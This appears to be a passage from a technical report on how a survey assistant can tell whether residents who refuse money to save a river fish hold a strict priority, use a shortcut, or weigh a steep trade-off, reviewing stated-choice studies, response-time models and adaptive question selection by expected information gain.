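Choices alone do not show whether a resident read the figure for money. Records of how long people take and where they look can help, and Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Response Time and Attention Duration in Bayesian Preference Learning*, built both into a preference-learning model. It starts with a range of possible value functions, U, each of which scores an option by adding up points for its features. It then updates their probabilities using three kinds of evidence:

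P(U | data) ∝ P(U) × P(choices | U) × P(response times | U) × P(viewing times | U)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". Multiplying the last three terms assumes that the three kinds of evidence are independent of one another once U is known.

The model assumes that people decide faster when one option is much better. In the version that worked best, the average response time is 1 / exp(c₁d + c₂), where d is the difference between the two options' scores, c₁ is how strongly that difference affects the person's speed, and c₂ reflects their general speed. If c₁ is 2, raising d from 0.1 to 0.6 cuts the average time by 63%. The model treats viewing times the same way, one feature at a time, so a long look at a feature suggests that the options differ little on it.

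Jiang and colleagues tested the model on 30 students, who each made 30 choices between real mobile phone contracts while an eye tracker recorded what they looked at. Each contract had six features, such as the monthly fee and the data allowance. The model learned from part of each student's answers and predicted 81.8% of the rest correctly, which was 11.2% better than a model that used only the choices. Most versions that used only one kind of timing improved less, and one that used only response times did slightly worse than the choices-only model.

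This is useful evidence that response times carry information about preferences, whereas most of the experiments above involve facts or gambles. But the model's estimates could be badly wrong for a resident under S. Someone who reads only the line about fish will answer quickly, and the model treats a quick answer as evidence that one plan is far better. It would therefore estimate an even higher value for the fish than the choices alone suggest. A person who finds the trade offensive may also refuse it quickly and confidently, so speed alone cannot distinguish a shortcut from a protected value.

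Viewing times are ambiguous in a different way. The students looked longest at the monthly fee (4.4 seconds on average) and least at the initial deposit (1.4 seconds). Jiang and colleagues interpret long looks as a sign that a feature is important, but in their formula a long look indicates that the options differ little on that feature. Both may be true, in which case the same viewing time can raise or lower a feature's estimated value.

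Whether the resident looked at the saving at all is easier to interpret. Suppose a person using the fish-only rule looks at the saving 10% of the time, and a person weighing fish against money looks at it 95% of the time. With the earlier settings for relaxed conditions, if a resident keeps the fish at $500, the odds favor C over S by about 15 to 1. If the eye tracker shows that they looked at the saving before answering, the odds rise to about 45 to 1. If they never looked, the odds are close to even, so the answer is almost no evidence for either.

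The same reasoning does not work for L. A resident with a strict priority has little reason to read about money when only one plan keeps the fish, so L and a surviving shortcut both predict that the resident won't look. The assistant therefore has to make sure that people know the saving before they answer, rather than wait to see whether they look.

Looking at both features doesn't prove that a person weighs them, either. Atun and colleagues simulated people who decide each choice on a single feature, picked at random but with more important features more likely to be picked. An analysis of these choices produced the same pattern of weights as a true weighted average would.

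Response times could help distinguish people who weigh every quality from people who use one quality at a time. Suppose three qualities of job candidates have weights of 3, 2 and 1. In one pair, the candidates score 8, 2, 2 and 2, 8, 6. In another, they score 6, 4, 2 and 4, 6, 2. The weighted averages differ by a third of a point in both pairs, so a person who weighs everything should take equally long over each. A person who uses one quality at a time should be faster on the first pair, because those candidates are far apart on every quality. The results of an experiment with real people by Atun and colleagues did not fit the one-quality rule and supported a fast weighted average.

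Changing the price in the river questions gives a simpler test. A resident who sometimes decides only on fish and sometimes only on money might take the money a third of the time, which could look like a trade-off. But when they decide on money alone, they would accept $50 as readily as $900.

### Why a shortcut may survive easier conditions

According to another account of how people choose a way of deciding, they learn from experience which ways have worked well and keep using them, rather than weighing the pros and cons of a shortcut each time. The students in Payne and colleagues' first experiment did seem to learn. The 15-second limit made their choices worse in the first half, but by the second half they did about as well with the limit as without it. People answering a questionnaire about values get no feedback when they choose badly, so a habit they formed under pressure elsewhere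 could continue indefinitely.

The same students also opened fewer boxes in the second half when they had no time limit. They may have become more efficient, or a habit from the timed choices could have carried over, since timed and untimed choices came in random order. An assistant comparing the two conditions should put them in separate sessions and ask some residents the untimed questions first.

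People may also leave extra time unused. In Krueger and colleagues' experiment, participants could reveal as many payoffs as they liked before choosing, yet 394 of the 2,368 chose without revealing any on more than half of their turns. They were online workers who earned most of their money from a bonus that depended on their choices, so they could earn more by choosing carefully, but perhaps also by finishing early and moving on to another job. The phone-contract choices took 28.6 seconds on average, but the fastest took one second, which is hardly enough time to read 12 figures.

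The most serious difficulty is that most of these experiments had right answers. Which country has higher output is a matter of fact, and in the gambles and the job-candidate task the experimenter supplied the weights, so people only had to read the numbers and combine them. Nobody can give the resident the right weight for a species of fish. Better conditions make it easier to read about the plans, but the resident still has to judge how much the species is worth to them, a judgment that Baron found almost painful. A resident who has read everything may keep choosing the fish to avoid making that judgment. S would then still be true under conditions the assistant regards as relaxed.

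### What to set and what to check

For the relaxed questions, the assistant should remove the deadline and any reward for finishing early, for instance by paying per fixed session rather than per questionnaire. It should show both plans side by side, with every fact visible and the differences calculated, and vary the order of the lines. If the saving changes from $200 to $900, the assistant should point out the change, since a resident who has seen many similar questions may have stopped reading that line.

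Two checks can help show whether the resident took in the information. In the first, both plans keep the fish, but one saves $300 more. L, S and C all predict that the resident will take the cheaper plan, so choosing the other suggests that they weren't reading. Someone who was guessing would pass one such question half the time, but would pass five in a row only 1 time in 32.

However, a resident who looks at money only when the plans tie on fish would also pass. The second check covers this case. After a question in which only one plan keeps the fish, the assistant hides the plans and asks how much plan B would have saved. If the resident can't say, they did not weigh the money, and the assistant should show the question again before drawing any conclusion from their choice. A correct answer shows that they have at least read the figure. They will probably also read the next figure more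 carefully, which helps, because the aim is to learn what they choose when they know what is on offer.

The assistant should then use these checks to set c, the difficulty of deciding in the model of S. If a resident had unlimited time but answered in two seconds and couldn't recall the saving, setting c to 0 would wrongly treat their answer as a considered refusal, even though only the time limit had changed.

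## Offering stakes and options that could reveal a trade-off

Easier conditions help people weigh what is on offer, but they can't expose a rate of $300 if no question offers more than $200.

Hess, Rose and Polak (2010), in *Non-trading, lexicographic and inconsistent behaviour in stated choice data*, explain the problem in terms of limits. A resident who keeps the fish at $200 but takes the money at $500 has a rate between those two limits. But a resident who keeps the fish at $50, $120 and $200 has given only a lower limit of $200, and the first two answers add nothing to the third. If a statistical model has to produce a rate for this person anyway, its assumptions determine the upper end, which may be far too high.

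### Surveys in which people choose by one feature

Economists often run stated choice surveys, in which people make hypothetical choices between options described by a few features. Many respondents always pick the option that is best on one particular feature. In *Identifying and analysing dominant preferences in discrete choice experiments*, Scott (2002) studied 3,891 responses from parents and guardians of young children about doctors' care at night and on weekends. Of these respondents, 58% always favored a doctor who seemed to listen, 10% always favored a shorter wait and 7% always favored a doctor from their own practice. Some of them had not ranked their favored feature as most important, which made their apparent priority doubtful. Using a stricter definition, Scott concluded that 45% of respondents had a dominant preference. The complexity of the choices and people's past experiences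 both influenced who had one.

In *Lexicographic answering in travel choice*, Killi, Nossum and Veisten (2007) compared three Norwegian surveys of travelers. Each question offered two trips that differed on three or four features, and the questions came in blocks of six or nine. The shares below are the proportions of people who based every choice in a block on the same feature.

| Travelers | Share choosing by one feature | Most common feature |
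|---|---|---|
| Car commuters in rush-hour traffic | 21–24% | travel time |
| Public transport users in Oslo | 26–33% | price |
| Bus passengers in Tønsberg | 22–30% | price or avoiding a transfer |
| Car drivers in Tønsberg | 41% | parking fee |

The survey software chose each pair of trips to be as informative as possible given the person's earlier answers. This did not prevent the pattern, because the software could only use the levels it was given, which for most features were the value on the person's usual trip and 25% above or below it.

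That restricts the trade-offs a survey can offer. If a commuter's usual trip costs €2 and takes 30 minutes, the largest price difference is €1 and the smallest time difference is 7.5 minutes, so the faster trip never costs more than €8 per hour saved. A commuter willing to pay €10 an hour will choose it every time. Widening both ranges to 50% doesn't raise the limit, because the largest price difference is then €2 and the smallest time difference is 15 minutes, which is still €8 an hour. To offer a higher rate, researchers have to widen the price range by more than the time range.

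Killi and colleagues concluded that people chose by one feature mainly because steep trade-offs were combined with narrow ranges. Car commuters who always took the faster trip tended to have higher incomes, and public transport users who always took the cheaper one tended to have lower incomes, as one would expect if they were weighing time against money. Among the car commuters who chose by one feature, only 36% said that just one feature had decided their choices. Few people in any of the surveys said they had concentrated on one feature to make choosing easier, and one-feature choosing did not become more common as people tired.

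This evidence is indirect. People may invent good reasons for their answers afterward, and a high earner who values time also has more reason to rush through a survey. Killi and colleagues acknowledge that a better test would have given different groups different ranges. The pattern was also less stable than the table suggests, since roughly a fifth of the car commuters chose by travel time in each block but only 8% did so in all three.

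Sælensminde (2006), in *Causes and consequences of lexicographic choices in stated choice studies*, found that people made these choices both because they simplified and because the options differed too much. If one trip takes 20 minutes and the other 90, a small difference in fare will rarely change which one people choose. The river questions have the same problem, since one plan keeps the whole species and the other loses it. The assistant can correct this by increasing the amount of money or reducing the harm.

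Chance produces some of these patterns too. A resident who keeps the fish 80% of the time has a 26% chance of doing so six times in a row. In *Inconsistent and Lexicographic Choices in Stated Preference Analysis*, Rouwendal and de Blaeij (2004) used the logistic choice rule to predict how many people would appear to choose by one feature. The actual number was much larger, so careless or undecided answers were not enough to explain it.

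Narrow ranges can also distort the rates that researchers infer. Campbell, Hutchinson and Scarpa (2006), in *Lexicographic Preferences in Discrete Choice Experiments*, describe a survey of 600 Irish adults about improving wildlife habitats, rivers and lakes, hedgerows and pastures. Each question offered two improvement plans, which cost the respondent between €15 and €80 a year in tax, and a free option of doing nothing. Afterward, the interviewers asked the 564 people who had chosen a plan at least once which features they had considered. Of these, 19% had considered only one feature, most often rivers and lakes, and 64% had considered all five. Nearly a third had ignored the cost.

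Campbell and colleagues estimated that people would pay an average of €548 a year for extensive work on rivers and lakes, assuming that everyone weighed every feature. The estimate fell to €242 when they gave no weight to the features people said they had ignored. Even the lower figure is three times the highest tax in the survey. Campbell and colleagues think that people mostly ignored features that did not matter to them. But someone who ignores a cost of €80 may carefully consider one of €400, and the survey did not include costs that high.

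### Follow-ups that raised the compensation

Whether people appear willing to trade time for money can depend on the range of prices they are offered. Van de Kaa (2017), in *Establishing the relevance of non-compensatory choice algorithms from stated choice surveys*, reanalyzed the answers of 7,147 Dutch travelers to 12 questions about time and money. When the faster trip cost 6 guilders per hour saved, 91% chose it, but at 36 guilders only 13% did. Apart from mistaken answers, then, at most 13% of these travelers can have always put time first. If the survey had stopped at 6 guilders, 91% would have appeared to. In one question, one trip was both slower and more expensive than the other, and 3% chose it, which gives a rough idea of how often people answer by mistake.

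Van de Kaa found that weighted sums explained most people's sets of answers, provided that losses could count for more than gains of the same size. One-feature rules and similar shortcuts added very little to the explanation. But these questions had only two features, so people had little need for a shortcut.

Another approach is to keep changing the offer until the person accepts. Cairns, van der Pol and Lloyd (2002), in *Decision making heuristics and the elicitation of preferences*, based each trade-off on the person's previous answers and concluded that people were expressing preferences rather than using simple rules. Cairns and van der Pol (2004), in *Repeated follow-up as a method for reducing non-trading behaviour*, asked 203 university students to weigh how long a future state of health would last against when it would occur. After repeated follow-up questions, only one student had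 never traded.

However, few people have a moral rule about the timing of their own health, and priorities seem harder to remove when the subject is nature. *Dispositions for Lexicographic Preferences of Environmental Goods* (Rosenberger, Peterson and colleagues, 2001) describes an experiment in which people chose between public goods, private goods and sums of money. The sums ran from $10 to $700 for one group and from $10 to $9,000 for the other. Some people in each group still appeared to have strict priorities. The results also suggested that people who see protecting nature as a duty tend to use noncompensatory rules.

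Concern for fairness can lead to similar refusals. *Preferences for Equality in Environmental Outcomes* (Cropper, Krupnick and Raich, 2016) found that 30% of respondents always preferred an equal distribution of health risks to an unequal one, even when the unequal one made everyone better off. Higher compensation should therefore reveal many hidden trade-offs about time, money and convenience, but fewer about fish. These studies differ too much in their methods and respondents for us to estimate how many fewer.

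### How wide and how full a menu should be

A menu with too many options can hide a trade-off. *Randomized Algorithms*, an article on inferring lexicographic rules from choices, uses the motivating example of a person who faces many options without enough time, information or ability to compare them all. Such a person may discard every plan that loses the fish without noticing that one of them saves $900.

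But a menu that is easy to read can be too narrow. Killi and colleagues warn that the remedies conflict, since wider ranges and extra questions may make the task harder and encourage the shortcuts the survey is trying to rule out.

The assistant can avoid much of this conflict by keeping each screen small and varying what appears across screens. Plan A always keeps the fish, while Plan B loses them and saves $250 on one screen, $2,000 on another and $500 on a third. The resident compares only two plans at a time, but the full set covers a wide range. The number of screens also matters, because Hess and colleagues note that people are more likely to appear to choose by one feature when there are few questions, and more likely to contradict themselves through boredom when there are many. Killi and colleagues' respondents answered 18 to 30 questions in about half an hour, and around 10% gave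 up before the end.

Range also includes the kinds of benefit offered. Killi and colleagues point out that people may appear to have a strict priority because the survey leaves out something they care about. A resident may turn down every sum of money but accept the loss of the species if plan B would protect 40 homes from flooding. This resident ranks the fish above money, but not above everything. A few screens should offer benefits other than money, such as flood protection, cleaner drinking water or the recovery of a different species.

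### Choosing an option and naming an equal amount

The form of the question can make one feature dominate even when the range is wide. Tversky, Sattath and Slovic (1988) showed this in *Contingent weighting in judgment and choice* with two programs to reduce deaths on Israeli roads. Program X would cut deaths to 500 a year and cost $55 million, while Program Y would cut them to 570 and cost $12 million. When people were asked to choose, 67% took X. Other people saw the same programs with one number missing, such as the cost of X, and filled in a value that would make the two equally attractive. Only 4% of them gave a number that implied a preference for X.

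Program X costs $43 million more and saves 70 more lives, or about $614,000 per additional life. Most people who chose between the programs were apparently willing to pay that, while almost everyone who filled in a number gave one that implied a lower rate. Tversky, Sattath and Slovic called this the prominence effect. The more important feature has more influence when people choose than when they do matching, which means naming the amount that would make the options equally attractive. They suggested that people look for a good reason when they choose, such as "it saves more lives." Matching requires a number, so people have to think about how much of one thing is worth how much of the other.

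For the river, a matching question would be "How much would plan B have to save each household per year for you to find the two plans equally good?" The resident should also be able to answer that no amount would be enough. Suppose they say $400 but then choose to keep the fish when plan B saves $600. Under the logistic rule with a rate of $400 and α at 2, that should happen only about 2% of the time. The mismatch is unlikely to be a slip and may well be due to the prominence effect.

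Neither answer is necessarily the true rate. Asking for a sum of money draws attention to money, so matching may understate the value of the fish just as choosing may overstate it. People who have never put a price on a species may also name a round number to get past the question. A resident may demand more money to give up fish already in the river than to forgo bringing the fish back, and Rosenberger, Peterson and Loomis (2002), in *Applying a Method of Paired Comparisons to Measure Economic Values*, expect lower values when people choose between two gains. The assistant should use the same wording for both questions, or it may mistake an effect of loss for an effect of prominence.

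The assistant can ask the matching question in one session and offer choices in a later one, so that the resident is less likely to repeat a number from memory. The choices should include savings below, moderately above and far above the amount the resident named. If the resident named $400, the savings could be $200, $600 and $1,600.

| Matching answer | Choices | Most likely reading |
|---|---|---|
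| $400 | takes $600 | trades at a rate near $400 |
| $400 | keeps the fish at $600, takes $1,600 | trades, but gives the fish more weight when choosing |
| $400 | keeps the fish at every price | the two answers conflict, so show the resident both and ask which they stand by |
| No amount | takes the money at some price | refuses a trade in general but accepts a particular one |
| No amount | keeps the fish at every price | strict priority, very steep trade-off or protest |

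This pairing is a proposal. Tversky, Sattath and Slovic compared groups of people, and a difference between groups doesn't show how well the two questions would diagnose an individual resident.

People may also answer in protest, to influence policy. Hess and colleagues give the example of drivers so opposed to road tolls that they never choose a toll road in a survey, however much time it would save. Similarly, a resident who would accept $800 may say "no amount" because they fear that naming a figure would help the town justify losing the fish. Asking for their reasons can reveal this, as can explaining how the town will use the answers.

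### Raising the offer step by step

If a resident names an amount, the assistant can start with offers near it. Otherwise, the assistant can start by offering a saving of $250 and double it after each refusal. When the resident accepts, the assistant tries the midpoint between the highest saving they refused and the lowest they accepted.

Under S, the relaxed resident refuses $250, accepts $500 and then accepts $375, so their rate is between $250 and $375. Under C, they refuse $250 and $500, accept $1,000 and then refuse $750, so their rate is between $750 and $1,000. Under L, they refuse every offer. Six offers are enough to go from $250 to $8,000.

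A resident could accept an offer by mistake and end the series of rising offers too soon. If a resident with a strict priority gives the wrong answer 2% of the time, they have an 11% chance of mistakenly accepting at least one of the six offers. The assistant should therefore repeat any offer the resident accepts, after a few unrelated questions, before concluding that they would make the trade. The chance of making the same mistake twice on a given offer is about 1 in 2,500, unless the resident remembers the first answer and repeats it. Killi and colleagues add that people's earliest answers may be unreliable because they are still learning the task, so the assistant should first ask a few practice questions about something else.

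Raising the offer after each refusal can also encourage the resident to hold out for more. Rosenberger, Peterson and Loomis avoided this in an experiment with consumer goods by pairing each good with several sums of money in random order. They inferred each person's value for a good from the point at which the person switched from choosing the good to choosing the money. At the end, their program repeated the pairs that had produced circular choices, along with ten randomly selected pairs that had not. The median values generally agreed with market prices, which is encouraging, but a river species has no market price to check against.

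For the river, the assistant could use the ladder to find the approximate range and then, in a later session, repeat the offers around the switching point in random order. If the resident refused every offer on the way up but takes $1,000 when offered it alone, they were probably holding out for a higher offer. A resident who switches at about the same point both times gives much better evidence of a rate.

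### When an offer is too large to believe

Hess and colleagues warn that very large incentives make a survey less realistic, which may itself affect the answers. The town's finances set a first limit on how much a realistic question can offer. If the river costs the town $10 million a year and there are 5,000 households, no river plan can save each household more than $2,000 a year. An offer of $8,000 needs another source of money, such as a power company that wants to build a dam, and the question should name that source.

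Residents may still doubt the offer. *Scenario adjustment in stated preference research* describes how people assume that an option will turn out differently for them than the survey says. Suppose a resident thinks there is a 95% chance that a promised $1,000 would arrive, a 60% chance for $2,000 and a 10% chance for $8,000. If they multiply each amount by its chance, the offers are worth $950, $1,200 and $800 to them, so the largest offer is worth the least.

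A resident with a rate of $1,000 would then refuse $1,000, accept $2,000 and refuse $8,000. That reversal suggests the resident doubts the largest offer, because neither a strict priority nor an ordinary trade-off predicts it when people believe the offers. A resident with a rate of $1,500 would refuse all three and so give the same answers as L. To detect such doubt, the assistant can ask after each large offer how likely the resident thinks households are to receive the money. It should stop raising the saving once the believed value stops increasing, here at $2,000.

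Even when people believe a very large offer, accepting it may not contradict their first priority. A resident whose first priority is the number of surviving species might take $8,000 a year and spend it on saving two species elsewhere, which would serve that priority. The assistant should therefore ask what the money would be for.

If the resident refuses every offer they believe, the assistant should record the highest value they believed as a lower limit on their rate, rather than an infinite rate. In this example, the limit is $1,200, regardless of the figure on the screen.

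## Choosing the next question and its conditions

Six savings, two sets of conditions and a few benefits other than money give the assistant dozens of possible screens, but a resident may have patience for about twenty. Many would be a waste of time, such as another hurried $200 question. The assistant can avoid these by calculating how much it is likely to learn from each question before asking it.

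### The procedure

The program that chooses the questions repeats a short loop:

1. Give a starting probability to each explanation, and to each possible value of any unknown quantity in it, such as the trade-off rate under C.
2. Calculate the expected information gain of every available pair of question and conditions.
3. Ask the question with the highest gain, under the conditions that go with it.
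4. Use the answer to update the probabilities.
5. Stop if the results meet a rule fixed in advance. Otherwise, go back to step 2.

Step 2 needs a measure of uncertainty. The usual choice is entropy, which Swait and Adamowicz used to measure how hard a choice is. Here it measures how unsure the learner is about the explanation:

H(m) = −Σ P(m) log₂ P(m)

m stands for an explanation, and the sum covers all of them. The result is in bits. It is 0 when the learner is certain, 1 when two explanations are equally likely and 1.58 when three are. The expected information gain of question q under conditions c is the uncertainty now minus the average uncertainty after the answer:

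Gain(q, c) = H(m) − Σ P(y | q, c) × H(m | y, q, c)

The sum is over the possible answers y. P(y | q, c) is the probability of each answer, averaged over the explanations, and H(m | y, q, c) is the uncertainty that would remain after that answer. In step 4, the learner uses Bayes' rule to multiply the probability of each explanation by how likely that explanation made the answer, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

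There is an equivalent formula that is easier to work out by hand:

Gain(q, c) = H(y) − Σ P(m) × H(y | m, q, c)

H(y) is the uncertainty about the answer, and the second term is the average uncertainty that would remain if the learner were given the right explanation. So a good question has an answer the learner can't predict now but could predict if given the explanation.

### The river example

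Suppose L, S and C each start with a probability of one third, with rates of $300 under S and $800 under C. For simplicity, suppose also that a resident under S always uses the shortcut when hurried and never when relaxed, and that everyone gives the wrong answer 5% of the time.

For a hurried $200 question, the chance of keeping the fish is 95% under all three explanations. The answer can't change the probabilities of the explanations, so the information gain is 0 bits.

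For a relaxed $1,000 question, the chance that the resident keeps the fish is 95% under L and 5% under S and C, or 35% on average. The uncertainty about the answer is 0.93 bits. Of that, 0.29 bits comes from mistakes and would remain even if the learner knew the explanation. The remaining 0.65 bits is the expected information gain about the explanation. If the resident keeps the fish, the probability of L rises from 33% to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.05 + 0.05), or about 90%.

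| Question | Expected gain | L / S / C after "fish" | L / S / C after "money" |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200, hurried | 0 bits | 33 / 33 / 33% | 33 / 33 / 33% |
| $1,000, hurried | 0.65 bits | 49 / 49 / 3% | 5 / 5 / 90% |
| $500, relaxed | 0.65 bits | 49 / 3 / 49% | 5 / 90 / 5% |
| $1,000, relaxed | 0.65 bits | 90 / 5 / 5% | 3 / 49 / 49% |

Three of the questions tie because each one separates a single explanation from the other two. The hurried $1,000 question separates C from L and S, because only a resident under C notices the offer and takes it. The tie depends on equal starting probabilities. If S started at 60% and the others at 20%, the relaxed $500 question would provide 0.69 bits and the relaxed $1,000 question only 0.49.

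Suppose the learner breaks the tie by asking the relaxed $1,000 question, and the resident takes the money. L falls to 3%, and the best next questions are the relaxed $500 question and the hurried $1,000 question, each with a gain of 0.71 bits. If the resident also takes $500, S rises to 95%.

If the resident keeps the fish at $1,000 instead, the best next question is the same one repeated. Its gain is 0.29 bits, compared with 0.16 for each of the other two, because if L is false, the most likely reason is that the first answer was a mistake. A second refusal raises the probability of L to 99% if mistakes are independent.

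That 99% also depends on assuming that C can only mean a rate of $800. Suppose C's one-third probability is instead split equally between rates of $800, $1,600 and $5,000. One refusal of $1,000 under relaxed conditions then raises L to only 58% and leaves C at 39%, nearly all of it on the two higher rates. A second refusal of the same offer hardly helps, so the learner has to offer more money.

### Deciding what to learn about

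When the learner is considering several possible rates, it can learn about the rate without learning much about the explanation. Suppose it gives L a probability of 20% and C 80%, split equally between rates of $800 and $1,600. It would gain 0.69 bits about the explanation and rate together from a relaxed $1,000 question, and 0.49 bits from a relaxed $2,000 question. But most of the 0.69 bits would be about which rate is right if C is true. The learner would gain only 0.12 bits about whether L or C is true from the $1,000 question, compared with 0.49 from the $2,000 question.

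An assistant that wants to know whether the priority is strict should therefore score each question by how much it expects to learn about the explanation from the answer, averaging over the unknown rates. Once L is unlikely, it can start scoring questions by how much it expects to learn about the rate.

Merker and colleagues included a learner with a similar narrow target in their robot simulations. It chose questions to learn about the features that earlier teaching had left unclear, but it kept the misleading starting probabilities from that teaching. It learned more slowly than a learner that corrected those probabilities first. The same could happen here if the assistant's starting probabilities come from hundreds of hurried answers and a model that omits S.

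### An adaptive survey of car buyers

The loop has worked in a survey of real people. Dzyabura and Hauser (2011), in *Active Machine Learning for Consideration Heuristics*, used it to find the screening rules of people who planned to buy a car. A screening rule rejects any car that lacks something, such as an acceptable brand, regardless of its other features. The survey covered 53 feature levels (particular brands, body styles, prices and so on), and a buyer could find each one acceptable or not, which makes about 9 quadrillion possible rules.

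There were too many rules to keep a separate probability for each, so the program kept one for each feature level. It first asked each respondent to build a car they would consider, which is efficient because accepting a car shows that all its features are acceptable, while rejecting one shows only that at least one is not. It then showed one car at a time and asked whether the respondent would consider it. Out of 357,210 possible cars, it scored only the 1,000 for which the respondent's answer was hardest to predict, which kept the wait between questions under a second.

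In simulations with 16 feature levels and no mistakes, the program needed about 13 questions after the first car to identify a rule, while 12 perfect questions would have been enough. Nine of its questions provided as much information as 32 from a standard fixed design.

Dzyabura and Hauser then tested the method on 872 people. Each person judged 29 cars, about half of them chosen by the program and half drawn at random from the best-selling models. After an unrelated task, each person judged another 29 cars, and the researchers tried to predict these answers.

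| Questions used | Correct, assuming screening rules | Correct, assuming weighted sums |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen by the program | 84.8% | 59.4% |
| Random best-sellers | 82.7% | 80.6% |

The program's questions improved the predictions from screening rules, though the gain looks small because people rejected most cars. Predicting that everyone would reject every car would have been right 82.0% of the time. Dzyabura and Hauser therefore relied mainly on a measure that balances the two kinds of wrong prediction, and the program's questions also did better on that measure.

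The same questions were much worse for estimating a weighted sum, because the program had chosen them to find out which features people rejected, and they revealed little about how much each feature counted. A river assistant that considered only strict priorities would have a similar problem, since it would have no reason to look for the price at which a resident switches. Including L, S and C from the start reduces this risk, as does mixing in some questions that the program did not choose. Dzyabura and Hauser mixed in such questions partly to add variety and partly to keep the program from concentrating too early on one set of possibilities.

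Their survey also supports the 5% error rate in the river example. Some cars appeared in both halves of the survey, and people gave the same answer 90.5% of the time. If each answer independently had a 5% chance of being a mistake, the two would match exactly that often.

However, the survey can't show whether a screening rule is a shortcut or a value, because everyone answered under the same conditions. By the program's estimates, 77% of people screened out cars priced at $12,000. Dzyabura and Hauser point out that these people might still buy a top-of-the-line Lexus at that price if offered one. The buyers had presumably learned that cheap cars are rarely worth a look. That is a shortcut like S, but in this survey it would look the same as a firm refusal.

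### Treating the conditions as part of the question

Relaxed questions at $500 and $1,000 can separate all three explanations, so the assistant could skip hurried questions as long as its relaxed conditions stop people from using the shortcut.

The gain falls when relaxed conditions might not stop residents from using the shortcut. Suppose half the residents under S still look only at the fish when they have plenty of time. The relaxed $1,000 question then gains 0.48 bits instead of 0.65, and a refusal raises L to 63% instead of 90%. The difference between 0.48 and 0.65 bits is one way to measure how much a clearer layout or a better comparison aid would help. Hurried questions are useful here because they show whether the conditions matter. A resident who refuses $1,000 in a hurry and takes it when relaxed has probably stopped using a shortcut.

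Dubey, Rubavicius and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design*, use the same formula to choose an experiment's setting. They simulated agents that click on the branches of a tree to reveal rewards, paying a fee for each click, and then choose a path. The agents differed in how many steps ahead they planned (one, two or three) and how many revealed rewards they could remember (two or five). The researchers then asked which tree size would best reveal an agent's planning and memory.

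They learned practically nothing from a tree two levels deep, as with a hurried $200 question. A tree five levels deep gave the most information for five of the six kinds of agent, but a tree three or four levels deep gave the most information per click for all six. They concluded that no single environment is best for every aim.

In one of their examples, the two-level tree correctly identified every agent that planned one step ahead and remembered two rewards, even though the tree provided almost no information. Across all six kinds of agent, however, it was right only one time in six, the same score a program would get by always guessing the same kind. An assistant that assumes L by default would likewise be right about every resident with a strict priority, without learning anything from them. A fair test therefore has to include residents under S and C too.

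Dubey and colleagues compared fixed environments and left choosing a new one after each answer to future work. In the river case, timed and untimed questions belong in separate sessions, so the assistant should choose the conditions once per session by comparing the total gain from a short series of timed questions with that from a short series of untimed ones.

The learner has to choose each question by its planned conditions, because those are all it knows beforehand. After the resident answers, it should update its probabilities using the conditions the resident experienced, as estimated from their response time and their recall of the saving.

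The loop will never select some of the most useful questions on its own. One is the reading check, in which both plans keep the fish. L, S and C all predict the same answer, so the check has a gain of zero, but its result affects how much weight the next answer deserves. The assistant can either schedule such checks by a fixed rule or add "not reading" as a fourth explanation, which would give them a positive gain.

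### Disliking a plan and finding it hard to judge

A resident may turn down a plan because they dislike it or because working out whether they like it is too much trouble. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2026), in *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose*, separate these reasons in a model of people who use AI assistants. The assistant proposes a change, such as an edit to a computer program, and the user accepts or rejects it:

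P(accept) = 1 / (1 + exp(−κ(ΔV − ρ × g(d))))

ΔV is how much better the change would be by the user's own values. The distance d is how far the proposal is from what the user has now, and g(d) measures how hard a change of that size is to evaluate. ρ is how much that difficulty deters this user, and κ is how consistently they respond to the balance of value and difficulty.

In the river example, plan B is the proposal, value is measured in hundreds of dollars, and κ is 1. Suppose plan B saves $1,000 and its 40-line description lowers one resident's total by 10 units. This resident has a rate of $300, so plan B would leave them $700 better off. Their total is 7 − 10 = −3, and they accept 5% of the time. A second resident has a rate of $1,300 and doesn't mind long descriptions. Their total is 10 − 13 = −3, so they also accept 5% of the time. The assistant can't distinguish these residents from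 a single refusal. But if it shortens the description so that the first resident's total drops by only 2 units, they will accept 99% of the time, while the second will still accept 5% of the time.

Zhu and colleagues keep each user's ρ fixed and vary the size of the proposal instead. They prove a result about which proposals reveal most about ρ, using Fisher information, which measures how sensitive the chance of an answer is to a small change in an unknown quantity:

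I = κ² × g(d)² × P(accept) × (1 − P(accept))

Tiny and huge changes both reveal almost nothing, because a tiny change is easy to evaluate at any value of ρ and everyone rejects a huge one. The most informative proposal lies between them, and the proof shows that it is always one the user will probably reject.

An example from Zhu and colleagues shows why. In it, κ is 1, ρ is 0.5, the value of a change equals its distance d, and g(d) is d². At a distance of 2, the user accepts half the time, and the information is 4. The product of the last two factors in the formula is at its maximum at this distance, so a slightly larger d hardly lowers it, while g(d)² rises fast. At a distance of 3, the user accepts only 18% of the time, but the information is about 12.

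This result assumes that the effort of evaluating proposals eventually grows faster than their value, and it takes the user's preferences as given. If the learner doesn't know those preferences, a user who refuses a complicated proposal may simply dislike it. In the river example, the assistant should therefore sometimes offer a complicated plan that the resident will probably refuse, and then offer the same plan in a simple form.

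Zhu and colleagues tested their method only on simulated users, whose answers followed the formula above. In one task, the assistant could make up to five proposals to lead the user to a goal that the assistant didn't know. When proposals were hard to evaluate, an assistant that planned two proposals ahead succeeded 52% of the time, compared with 22% for the best assistant that planned one ahead. When proposals were easier to evaluate, planning further ahead did not help.

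Dzyabura and Hauser, by contrast, found that looking two questions ahead brought negligible improvement and took over 13 minutes per question. The results may differ because their program only had to learn, while the assistant in the simulation also had to make progress and so needed a reason to use a proposal to learn. An assistant that only asks about rivers is closer to their car survey, so looking one question ahead will probably be enough, apart from scheduled checks.

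### Modelling what the resident pays attention to

Merker and colleagues use a response model in which each feature has an attention weight that can change from one question to the next:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−Σ βᵢwᵢdᵢ))

wᵢ is how much the person values feature i, dᵢ is how much better plan A is on that feature, and βᵢ is how much attention the person pays to it on this question. If β for money is 0, the resident chooses as if the saving did not exist, whatever its size. The fish-only rule under S is therefore a special case of this model.

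Merker and colleagues assume where a person's attention goes rather than inferring it from the answers. They treat the person as attending equally to every feature unless a note names certain features, in which case they set β to 0 for all the others. The river assistant can't rely on such an assumption, because it is trying to find out whether the resident considered the money. The mixture model for S gives it a probability that β for money was 0, which it can revise if the resident can recall the saving.

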